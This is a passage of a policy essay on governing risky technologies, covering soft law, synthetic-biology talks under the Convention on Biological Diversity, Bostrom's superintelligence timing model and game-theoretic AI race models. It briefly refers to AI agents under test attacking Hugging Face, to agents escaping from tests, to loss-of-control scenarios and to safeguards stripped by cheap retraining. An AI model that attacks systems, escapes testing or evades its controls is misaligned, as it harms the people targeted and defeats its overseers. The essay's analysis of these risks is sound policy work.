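Binding limits matter most for the states that have the dangerous capability. According to the Carnegie study, formal treaties are impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and progress is likely to begin with declarations and voluntary norms. Sharing AI's benefits could give other countries a reason to join. This sequence leaves binding limits, the hardest task, until last, which is a serious weakness if a catastrophe could come first.

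### A committee to find the gaps

Nobody directs a regime complex, and the Carnegie study concedes that without a "high-level conductor" the members of the complex may duplicate each other's work and leave gaps. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist then at Yale, had already proposed a way to fill that role in *Coordinating technology governance* (2015). They described a governance coordinating committee that would try to harmonise the various efforts to govern one technology. Their article, published in Issues in Science and Technology, opens with the example of CRISPR.

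The committee would have no power to regulate. It would follow the technology as it developed, look for serious risks that existing rules miss, and work with the people concerned to find a remedy. In their conference slides *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Marchant and Wallach (2013) wanted it to be lean, rely on soft law and avoid regulation where possible.

A committee for brain-machine interfaces might include officials from the medical, privacy and workplace regulators, neuroscientists, manufacturers, insurers and patients, with a small permanent staff. Suppose companies begin selling headsets that measure how alert a worker is. The medical regulator doesn't get involved because the makers don't claim to treat anything. The privacy regulator can punish misuse of the data but doesn't test devices, and the workplace regulator has never considered whether an employer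 may make drivers wear one.

In the spring the committee would publish a list of these gaps. Over the summer it would bring employers, unions and manufacturers together to write a code, perhaps one that forbids employers to use brain data when they dismiss people. In the autumn it would ask public bus companies to buy only from manufacturers that follow the code. At the end of the year it would report who had complied and, if few had, ask legislators for a law.

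Everyone could ignore this committee, because nobody has agreed to follow it as an orchestra's players agree to follow their conductor. A regulator may see it as an intruder, and a manufacturer can stay away from its meetings. The public might not trust the committee if the industry paid for it. Telling the committee to avoid regulation is also risky, because its members might keep looking for voluntary remedies long after the evidence favoured a law.

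Wallach and Marchant's *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018) extended the plan to AI and robotics. Wallach later became lead organiser of an international congress on AI governance. The Carnegie Council's *ICGAI Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021) covers the congress's session on linking separate initiatives. Although a congress can introduce people to each other, it can't monitor a technology throughout the year.

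### How soft law gains force

The bus companies matter in the headset example because soft law becomes hard to refuse once somebody with money or legal power adopts it. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen see soft law as a way to shape AI while governments are failing to create an enforceable international regime.

Public procurement influences firms that want government contracts, and insurance influences many others. If complying with a safety standard costs a manufacturer $300,000 a year but saves it $400,000 in premiums, even a manager with no interest in safety will probably comply. In a liability case after an accident, a court may treat a well-known standard as evidence of what reasonable care required, so a company that ignored it will have to explain why. Journals can refuse papers from scientists who skipped a safety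 review. This is a serious threat to academics, whose careers depend on publishing, but hardly any threat to a company that keeps its methods secret.

Genetics research offers an example of rules enforced through funding. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different sources. The guidelines are not a statute, but a university that accepts NIH money for such research must apply them to all of it, including experiments that a private company pays for there, and must have a committee to review the work. A university that breaks the rules can lose its NIH funding, but this threat does not affect a company that takes no NIH money.

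Without such pressure, soft law may achieve almost nothing. In 2024 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 UN treaty, created the Cali Fund, which asks companies that profit from genetic data to pay for protecting nature. Payments are voluntary and the rates only indicative, as campaigners noted in *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed*, a statement published by Scoop. The target is at least $1 billion a year, but when the members met again in October 2026, the conservation group WWF counted pledges of only $10,000, according to Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*.

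### Synthetic biology under the Convention on Biological Diversity

Members of the same convention also ask experts to look for new developments in synthetic biology, so that governments can respond early. The ETC Group, which was among those pressing for action, says campaigners first raised the subject there in 2010. The members agreed on a precautionary approach in November 2018 (Saez, 2018, *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology*), in the same week that the world learned of He Jiankui's gene-edited twins.

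Disputes over the scanning itself have since slowed the work. Third World Network, an advocacy group that favours stricter assessment, reports that one government at talks in 2022 saw "no urgency to discuss this matter". An earlier expert group had failed to decide whether synthetic biology counted as a new issue. In 2024 the members argued over whether to continue regular horizon scanning, and set up another expert group.

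Expert advice on synthetic biology reaches governments in stages. Organisations and governments first send written submissions, and specialists discuss the subject in an open online forum. The forum drew 347 participants from 64 countries in February and March 2026, though few came from biosafety organisations, according to *Keeping pace with synthetic biology* (2026), an article from the European biosafety association EBSA. An expert group then met in Montreal for four days in May. Its task, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026), was to identify the field's benefits and the possible good and bad effects of recent advances. Next, a scientific committee of governments prepares a draft decision, which the full conference adopts, changes or rejects.

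The experts named five priorities, including AI in biology, artificial cells and the use of engineered organisms in conservation. They also wanted more robust and precautionary assessment, according to *CBD* (Sirinathsinghji and Lim, 2026), an account written for Third World Network. But when governments met in Nairobi in late July, they could not agree on whether to have a new expert group. Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania wanted one, and the European Union and Japan had supported it in writing. Argentina wanted no new obligations, and Panama thought the group would be a poor use of resources. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), a reporting service that took no side in the dispute, also recorded differing views on the group.

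The proposal went to the October conference entirely in square brackets, which mark disputed text in UN negotiations. The only specific topics left in it were AI and conservation. Unless governments chose a broader option, the new group would not study artificial cells, the topic closest to mirror life.

Opponents of more scanning have a reasonable point about poorer countries. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026) argues that states need the capacity to research and benefit from synthetic biology more than they need further assessments. A ministry without biologists can do little with an expert report. However, the network promotes research that stricter assessment might delay. A country can also train biologists while an international group monitors the technology.

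The conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, closed on 31 October 2026 after adopting nearly 50 decisions, one of them on synthetic biology. The closing press release from the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), mentions that decision but does not give its terms. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) does not include synthetic biology among its headings for key outcomes. The press release therefore confirms that governments agreed on a text, but not that they kept the expert group. Several countries were also accused of obstructing the approval of key scientific reports during the fortnight, according to Geo News' *Nations commit to get nature goals back on track* (2026), and a Swiss negotiator protested on behalf of dozens of delegations that "science is not negotiable".

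### Gaps, weak forums and determined developers

Overlapping rules can protect people better than any single rule. Suppose three agencies each miss 30 per cent of dangerous projects, independently of one another. If every project needs approval from all three, only 0.3³, or about 3 per cent, of the dangerous ones get through. But if all three agencies use the same list of dangerous organisms, they will all miss whatever isn't on it, and the share that gets through may stay close to 30 per cent. If a developer needs only one approval, it can choose the most lenient agency.

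Existing lists may miss synthetic cells, for example. These range from mixtures of biochemicals that cannot reproduce to cells with a genome, as Tucholski (2026) explains in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*. Oversight that starts from a known organism or DNA sequence fits them poorly, and a project can end up with no institution responsible for it as it moves from research to use. Tucholski would pay more attention to what a system can do and where people intend to use it.

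Governments can also look for a lenient forum. A state that dislikes one body's rules may take the subject to another or found its own. According to the Carnegie study, this is especially common between rivals such as the United States and China. Duplication is hardest on small countries. A ministry with three specialists can't follow a dozen bodies, so its government may end up with rules it had no part in writing.

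Partial rules are weakest against a determined developer. A laboratory that needs no public contract or insurance, publishes nothing and works in a country outside the relevant treaty can ignore almost every pressure described here. This describes a secret weapons programme fairly well, though a headset company would be unlikely to operate this way. The United States, which has an enormous biotechnology industry, has never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, so even a strict decision in Yerevan would not have bound it.

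### Whether partial rules harden into treaties

Supporters of partial rules can answer that such rules often grow into treaties, as those on access to genetic resources did. In 2002 members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the voluntary Bonn Guidelines, which advised researchers and companies on how to get permission to use a country's plants, animals and microbes and how to share the benefits. In 2008 the members agreed on a roadmap for negotiating an international regime, and in October 2010 they adopted the binding Nagoya Protocol, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin records.

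Synthetic biology reached the convention's agenda at about the same time and still has no protocol of its own. Many engineered organisms fall under the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which lets a country decide whether to admit living modified organisms before anyone imports them for release into the environment. But that protocol deals mainly with movement across borders, so it does little to regulate what a laboratory makes and keeps within one country. Bargaining power probably explains some of the difference. Countries with many species wanted the Nagoya rules and controlled access to something foreign companies needed, whereas no similar group of countries controls what synthetic biologists need.

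*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) argues that strong agreements are hardest to reach while a technology is new, because its effects are uncertain and a few states have most of the capacity. Agreement becomes easier later, but by then industries and institutions have formed around the early rules, and states mostly make those rules binding without changing their substance.

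The history of genetic resources gives this argument some support. While governments were turning guidelines for physical samples into a treaty, the Nagoya Protocol, researchers were increasingly working with DNA sequences from online databases. States disagreed about whether the protocol covered these sequences, and fourteen years after Nagoya they responded by creating the Cali Fund, which relies on voluntary payments.

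## The view that coordinated restraint does more harm than good

Some people think that limits on transformative technologies, whether set by treaty or by voluntary code, would usually do more harm than the technologies themselves. They argue that people die when useful technologies are delayed, that courts and experience can deal with most accidents, that restraint helps unscrupulous rivals, and that restricting access concentrates power. Politicians often combine these arguments, but each needs its own evidence. A senator may, for example, think AI is extremely dangerous and still want the United States to build it before China does.

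### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. On this view, refusing to develop superintelligence is also dangerous, because people would keep dying of disease and ageing.

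People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Bostrom adds that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In that case the same sum would favour a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people, because 1,400 years for the survivors would raise the average. Few people would accept that bargain, so average life expectancy can't be the only test.

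The more realistic choice is how long to wait. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. A year's delay then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But each person also has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year, and so of losing an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, which costs about 2 points as well. Waiting is therefore barely worthwhile. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

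t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
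|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when research is slow but still useful. If research achieves nothing, waiting only means that more people die before the launch. These results are sensitive to the assumptions, however. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, it is best never to launch when the risk is 50 per cent and never falls. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life today, launching at once is best again.

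The choice of whose interests count matters even more. Bostrom considers only people who are now alive and leaves future generations for later work. The aim could instead be humanity's long-term survival. If other dangers bring a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), and the risk from AI again starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year's delay still cuts the risk from AI by 2 percentage points, while the other dangers lower the chance of survival by less than 0.1 points. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs AI against other dangers, and finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

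The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people would find such gambles absurd. In *Full speed ahead!*, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Nobody knows how to organise such a vote, but his point about people's preferences is fair, because many people care about their grandchildren or about humanity continuing, which a sum of their own life-years leaves out.

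Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. If he had to draw a practical lesson, it would be to move quickly towards the capability and then perhaps pause briefly before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. This approach depends on the system being harmless while they study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a pause between testing and release would not have prevented the attack.

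The harm done by delay also varies greatly between technologies. Delay does great harm when dying patients are waiting for a gene therapy, but almost none in the case of mirror bacteria. Even in AI, companies could keep making narrower medical tools during a halt to superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if such tools produced effective treatments for ageing, it could be worth waiting much longer for superintelligence.

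### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US free-market think tank, defends permissionless innovation, a general freedom to develop new technologies without asking first. The opposite default is the precautionary principle, under which developers must wait for a regulator to approve their work. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), Thierer argues that precaution does hidden harm by raising prices, keeping some products from ever appearing and preventing engineers from learning by trial and error. He cites a claim that regulation cut this learning short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation, and he thinks the best remedy for a technological risk is often more technology.

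Ordinary law fits this approach well. If a brain implant injures a patient, the patient can sue and the manufacturer pays, which gives other manufacturers a reason to improve their designs. No official has to foresee the fault. Most harms from new technologies are probably of this kind.

Liability works badly when the damage is greater than the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1,000 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. A $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth the money for society but not for the shareholders. Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer could cover the full amount.

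Trial and error also works only if people survive the errors. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls that unexpected fallout from the Castle Bravo bomb caused many deaths and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The physicists learned from that mistake, though it harmed other people. If a bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to learn from it.

Thierer partly agrees. He thinks precaution is easiest to justify when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he says that armed robots may require some of it. Mirror bacteria seem to qualify too. He therefore disagrees with supporters of restraint partly about which dangers justify precaution, and he complains that many critics define existential risk far too broadly.

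Thierer also cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that human life would probably end before the century did unless the world united under a single government. No such government emerged, and people survived. This is weak evidence, because surviving a danger once does not show that the risk was small. Thierer notes that the number of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, but he admits that nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to agreements and how much to the expense of the weapons. Expense will do much less to limit the spread of AI, because code is cheap to copy.

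### The lead over China

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the AI industry to slow down, and several rival executives supported him. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that Trump worried about losing America's edge over China. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and argued that winning would help to address the risks. He conceded that some regulation might be necessary but did not say what it would contain, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would never materialise.

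The administration and its allies also distrust the people asking for restraint. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), they dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Trump called the concerns a hoax and wondered why an industry's leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected regulatory capture, in which established firms obtain rules that hold back newer ones. These complaints conflict, since a rule that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect them from competitors. Sacks's suspicion still deserves an answer, because large companies can afford inspections and legal fees that would ruin a start-up. Rules that apply only to the most capable systems would reduce this problem.

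The strongest argument about rivals is that if only careful developers stop, a careless one will finish first. This is a good objection to the United States stopping alone. It is weaker against Amodei's proposal, which according to Garekar included safety standards shared among democratic governments and negotiations with China. If the United States and China slowed equally, neither would fall behind the other.

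A lead is also useful only if the leader keeps control. Suppose racing raises a country's chance of finishing first from 70 to 85 per cent, but raises the chance that the winner loses control from 10 to 30 per cent. The country's chance of finishing first and staying in control then falls from 63 per cent (0.7 × 0.9) to about 60 per cent (0.85 × 0.7). The chance that somebody loses control triples, and a loss of control could harm the country whoever finished first. Being ahead does not guarantee control, since the attack on Hugging Face came from one of the world's leading developers.

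A leader can also pause and use part of its lead to take precautions, though a country that always uses its lead to get further ahead gains no extra time for safety. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he adds that nobody knows for certain who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

The argument about rivals hardly applies to mirror bacteria, since the winner would gain nothing from being first.

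### Open models as protection

A company can restrict an AI system by keeping its weights secret and letting people use it only through the company's service. Supporters of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, object that this gives a few firms control over a tool that others need to defend themselves. A hospital that runs a good model on its own computers can search its software for flaws without sending data abroad.

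Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more broadly in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) that restricting access without a supervised alternative moves risks to places with less oversight. He says it also leaves most countries dependent on foreigners. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions (groups of data centres that rent out computing) with the chips that AI needs. China and the United States together have 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world has 52. Most countries cannot train a leading model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it to their own languages and laws.

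He cites three pieces of evidence that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. And in January 2025, despite American limits on chip exports, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it said rivalled leading systems at a fraction of the cost.

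This shows that some people get around restrictions, but not that the restrictions fail. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys about 5,000 chips, whereas the largest data centres have more than 100,000. Without the controls, the buyers might have bought many more. The survey covers office workers using forbidden chatbots, so it provides little evidence about what happens when companies withhold model weights. The argument depends on a comparison of the total harm under open and restricted access, which none of these findings provides.

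Gomes acknowledges the weakness of openness, citing an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by retraining it on ten examples for less than $0.20. He points out that this also worked on a closed model whose owner let customers retrain it. But that owner can stop offering the service when customers abuse it, and a company that keeps its weights secret can still publish them later, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

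The choice also affects how much time defenders have. If a new model is very good at finding security flaws, its developer can give hospitals and software companies access for several months before releasing the weights. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can start using it as early as defenders do. Early access is less useful in biology, where defences take longer to reach people. But when equally capable weights are already public, keeping another set secret achieves little and deprives honest users of a choice.

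Gomes proposes combining openness with chips that can record or limit what they run, overseen by an international body with functions like the IAEA's. Such chips might help supervise large data centres but would do little to control smaller models that already run on ordinary computers.

### Coordination without restraint

Few people who oppose restraint also oppose all coordination. Thierer rejects a global AI regulator and thinks pauses are futile because rival countries won't agree to them. Yet he calls continuous communication among countries, developers and professional bodies the most important strategy for dealing with the gravest risks. He would work through small groups of willing governments, such as the ten-member Digital Nations. He also suggests an international body that could write voluntary safety practices and perhaps award seals of approval to developers who follow them.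 The Trump administration has likewise agreed to plan a channel with China for warnings about AI incidents. Bostrom goes even further. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

Incident reports and shared safety research burden developers far less than a pause would, and they needn't reveal how to build a better product. They could begin while governments debate stronger measures. But relying on liability makes voluntary reporting harder, because a company that describes its own mistake may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. Sacks said that AI companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. In aviation, the US regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own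 unintentional violations. Lawmakers could offer AI developers something similar while still letting people they harm sue them.

Communication can only partly replace restraint. If reports showed that agents were escaping from tests more often each month, somebody would still have to stop the tests. Sacks would leave that decision to each company, even though a company that stopped alone would bear a commercial cost.

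### Findings that should change minds

People who favour speed should be more willing to wait if safety research proves productive. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 20 per cent, the best delay is eight months if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, but 2.6 years if it falls by 50 per cent a year. Treatments for ageing that came from narrower AI would also weaken the case for speed, since fewer people would die while waiting. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face, by a company that had already tightened its safeguards, should worry anyone who trusts trial and error, because it would suggest that developers were not learning fast enough from their mistakes.

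Supporters of restraint should reconsider if a pause ends without making systems measurably safer, because it would then have achieved too little to justify its drawbacks. They should also reconsider if the forbidden work continues in secret military laboratories, which Bostrom thinks a pause with an exemption for national security might encourage. A fall in successful cyberattacks on hospitals and power companies after developers released a powerful model's weights would be good evidence that openness helps defenders more than attackers, at least in computer security.

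## Whether competitors can afford to slow down

Supporters and opponents of restraint mostly agree that a developer who slows down alone loses ground. They disagree about whether it would gladly stay slow if its rivals slowed down too, or seize the chance to overtake them. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treats these possibilities as two different games.

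### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two hypothetical rival states, A and B, must each choose whether to hold back a dangerous technology or race to build it, without knowing what the other will do. In the tables below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race alone:

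| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI systems, illustrates this game with a defence minister negotiating over autonomous drones. A strict limit would keep the two sides level, but the minister's best outcome is to build more drones while the rival keeps to the limit.

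In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each state likes joint restraint best:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A should hold back if B does and race if B does, so there are two equilibria. Which one the states reach depends on trust. If q is the chance that B will hold back, A should hold back when

4q + 1(1 − q) > 3q + 2(1 − q),

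which is true when q is above one half. If being left behind were worth −6 instead of 1, A would have to be 89 per cent sure of B. Two states that both want restraint may therefore still race out of fear.

The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because each side would race even if it were sure the other would hold back. An agreement works only if the penalty for racing is larger than the one point a state gains by it. In the assurance game, good evidence that the other side is holding back is enough, but only if both sides prefer joint restraint to racing alone. If A has the preferences in the second table and B has those in the first, B will race, and A will race too because it expects this.

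### When losing control outweighs winning

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence would be an assurance game. States would race only if they expected it to give them a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful would also bring the greatest danger of war and loss of control. In their example, a state that is 90 per cent confident it can control its system faces a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival.

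Whether 10 per cent is enough depends on how a government weighs the prize against the disaster. Suppose joint restraint is worth 0, winning alone is worth 100 and losing control is worth −D. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × D,

which is negative only if D is more than 900. A leader who thinks losing control would be over nine times as bad as victory would be good should prefer joint restraint. If the leader puts the risk at 1 per cent, losing control would have to be 99 times as bad. The game therefore depends on what leaders believe about the risk. A president who considers it a hoax is in a prisoner's dilemma even if the danger is real.

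Whether a state can slow down also depends on how bad losing the race would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and one possible outcome is a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser remains safe. A state that expects to remain safe if its rival wins has less to fear from pausing.

Some competitors may not face a dilemma. In the game used by *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development scores more points in every round, and two reckless players score more per round than two careful ones. Over the whole race, two players who are always careful can expect 59 points each, while two who are always reckless can expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the chance that the risk they build up destroys everything they have won. Caution is therefore in their common interest only if p is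 above about 13 per cent. This may be why people who think the risks of AI are small see no problem for governments to solve.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the consultant Ali Dasdan takes the opposite view from Katzke and Futerman. He argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma and is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were. He points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. The drone example is weak evidence about AI laboratories, because countries already at war have little reason to hold back a weapon for their common good.

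### A race to skip precautions

Developers usually decide how many precautions to skip, rather than whether to race or stop. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

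A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Teams' capabilities range up to µ, so skill matters more compared with cutting corners when µ is larger. Dropping every precaution gains a team one point, which is a small advantage if µ is 10 and an overwhelming one if it is 0.1.

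The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own, so all teams choose the same s. Suppose one of them reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those victories are now less safe, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, at

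s = µ ÷ (en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ at 1, it comes to:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger. Halving the enmity between two bitter rivals removes the danger, but among ten it only cuts the chance of disaster from 90 to 80 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody can measure the model's parameter µ for real laboratories.

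Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster, which surprised the three researchers. For two bitter rivals with µ at 2, the risk is zero if neither knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. But with enmity and µ both at one half, the risk is higher when capabilities are private (78 per cent) than when they are public (67 per cent).

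Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and favouring research methods in which skipping precautions saves little time. In their model, however, merging raises the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a weak team that skipped precautions. Merging would also concentrate power.

### Luck and knowledge of rivals

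The best score always wins in that model, which leaves out the luck in research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put it back for a race between two states. A state's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the race's "decisiveness". If m is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning. If m is 20, the same lead gives 98 per cent. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small saving on safety is then almost sure to bring victory.

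Adding luck to the race changes the result about information. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically. The first effect is stronger when a lead has little influence on who wins, so openness is then safer than secrecy. Openness is more dangerous only in highly decisive races, where a lead matters much more. In one worked case, openness becomes more dangerous when m, the measure of decisiveness, reaches 6, at which point a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 77 per cent of the time.

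The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their main results. By 1942, American officials could forecast the remaining work fairly well, scientists were concealing their findings, and the government was spending heavily.

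Other cases illustrate the effects of secrecy, though they don't test the model. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Knowing the truth might have prevented a race. By contrast, South Africa secretly built several nuclear weapons without prompting its rivals to do the same.

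AI companies publish test results with most new models, so they can see roughly how their rivals are doing. Nobody knows whether this makes the race safer, because that depends on how decisive a lead would be. Publishing the scores of close rivals could be dangerous if a lead of a few months would let one company's systems improve themselves until no one else could catch up. If others can copy each advance within a year, publishing scores probably does more good than harm.

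Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This describes AI better, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test, not a finished product. Each side then benefits less from its own precautions. If two bitter rivals contribute equally to the overall risk, and neither knows its own capability, they choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions affected the risk.

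Rivals can sometimes end a race by making a deal. *The IAEA Solution* analyses one in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcement as long as both sides gain from keeping it. But if being first brings very large rewards, the deal works only when the gap between the rivals is the right size. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that, when the rivalry is moderate, a laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. On this view, helping a laggard catch up can be risky if the help includes the dangerous technology.

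### The unilateralist's curse

Things can go wrong even if nobody cares about winning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an early example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning parties decides for all. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier, thought a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

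If N laboratories judge independently, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking a dangerous step safe, the chance that at least one takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If ten laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a bad step, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. A rule for deciding as a group can lower this chance, but it will also block some steps that are safe and useful. In the table, each laboratory is also assumed to have a 40 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good step.

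| Rule | A dangerous step goes ahead | A good step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory may act alone | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| One chosen laboratory decides | 5% | 60% |
| At least two must approve | 9% | 99.8% |
| A majority must approve | 0.0003% | 63% |
| All ten must approve | Practically never | 0.6% |

A majority vote almost eliminates the mistake but loses more than a third of the good steps. On these figures, requiring a second laboratory to approve is a compromise that gives up little. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite form of the curse, because the most pessimistic laboratory decides for everyone, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution. All these rules work less well if the laboratories overlook the same thing.

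Bostrom and colleagues think people would usually accept a majority vote among those able to act. If these actors can't communicate, each should imagine how the vote would go and follow the result. But a laboratory that gave up a line of research because it seemed too dangerous would lose its vote, since it could no longer take the step, and only the optimists would be left to vote.

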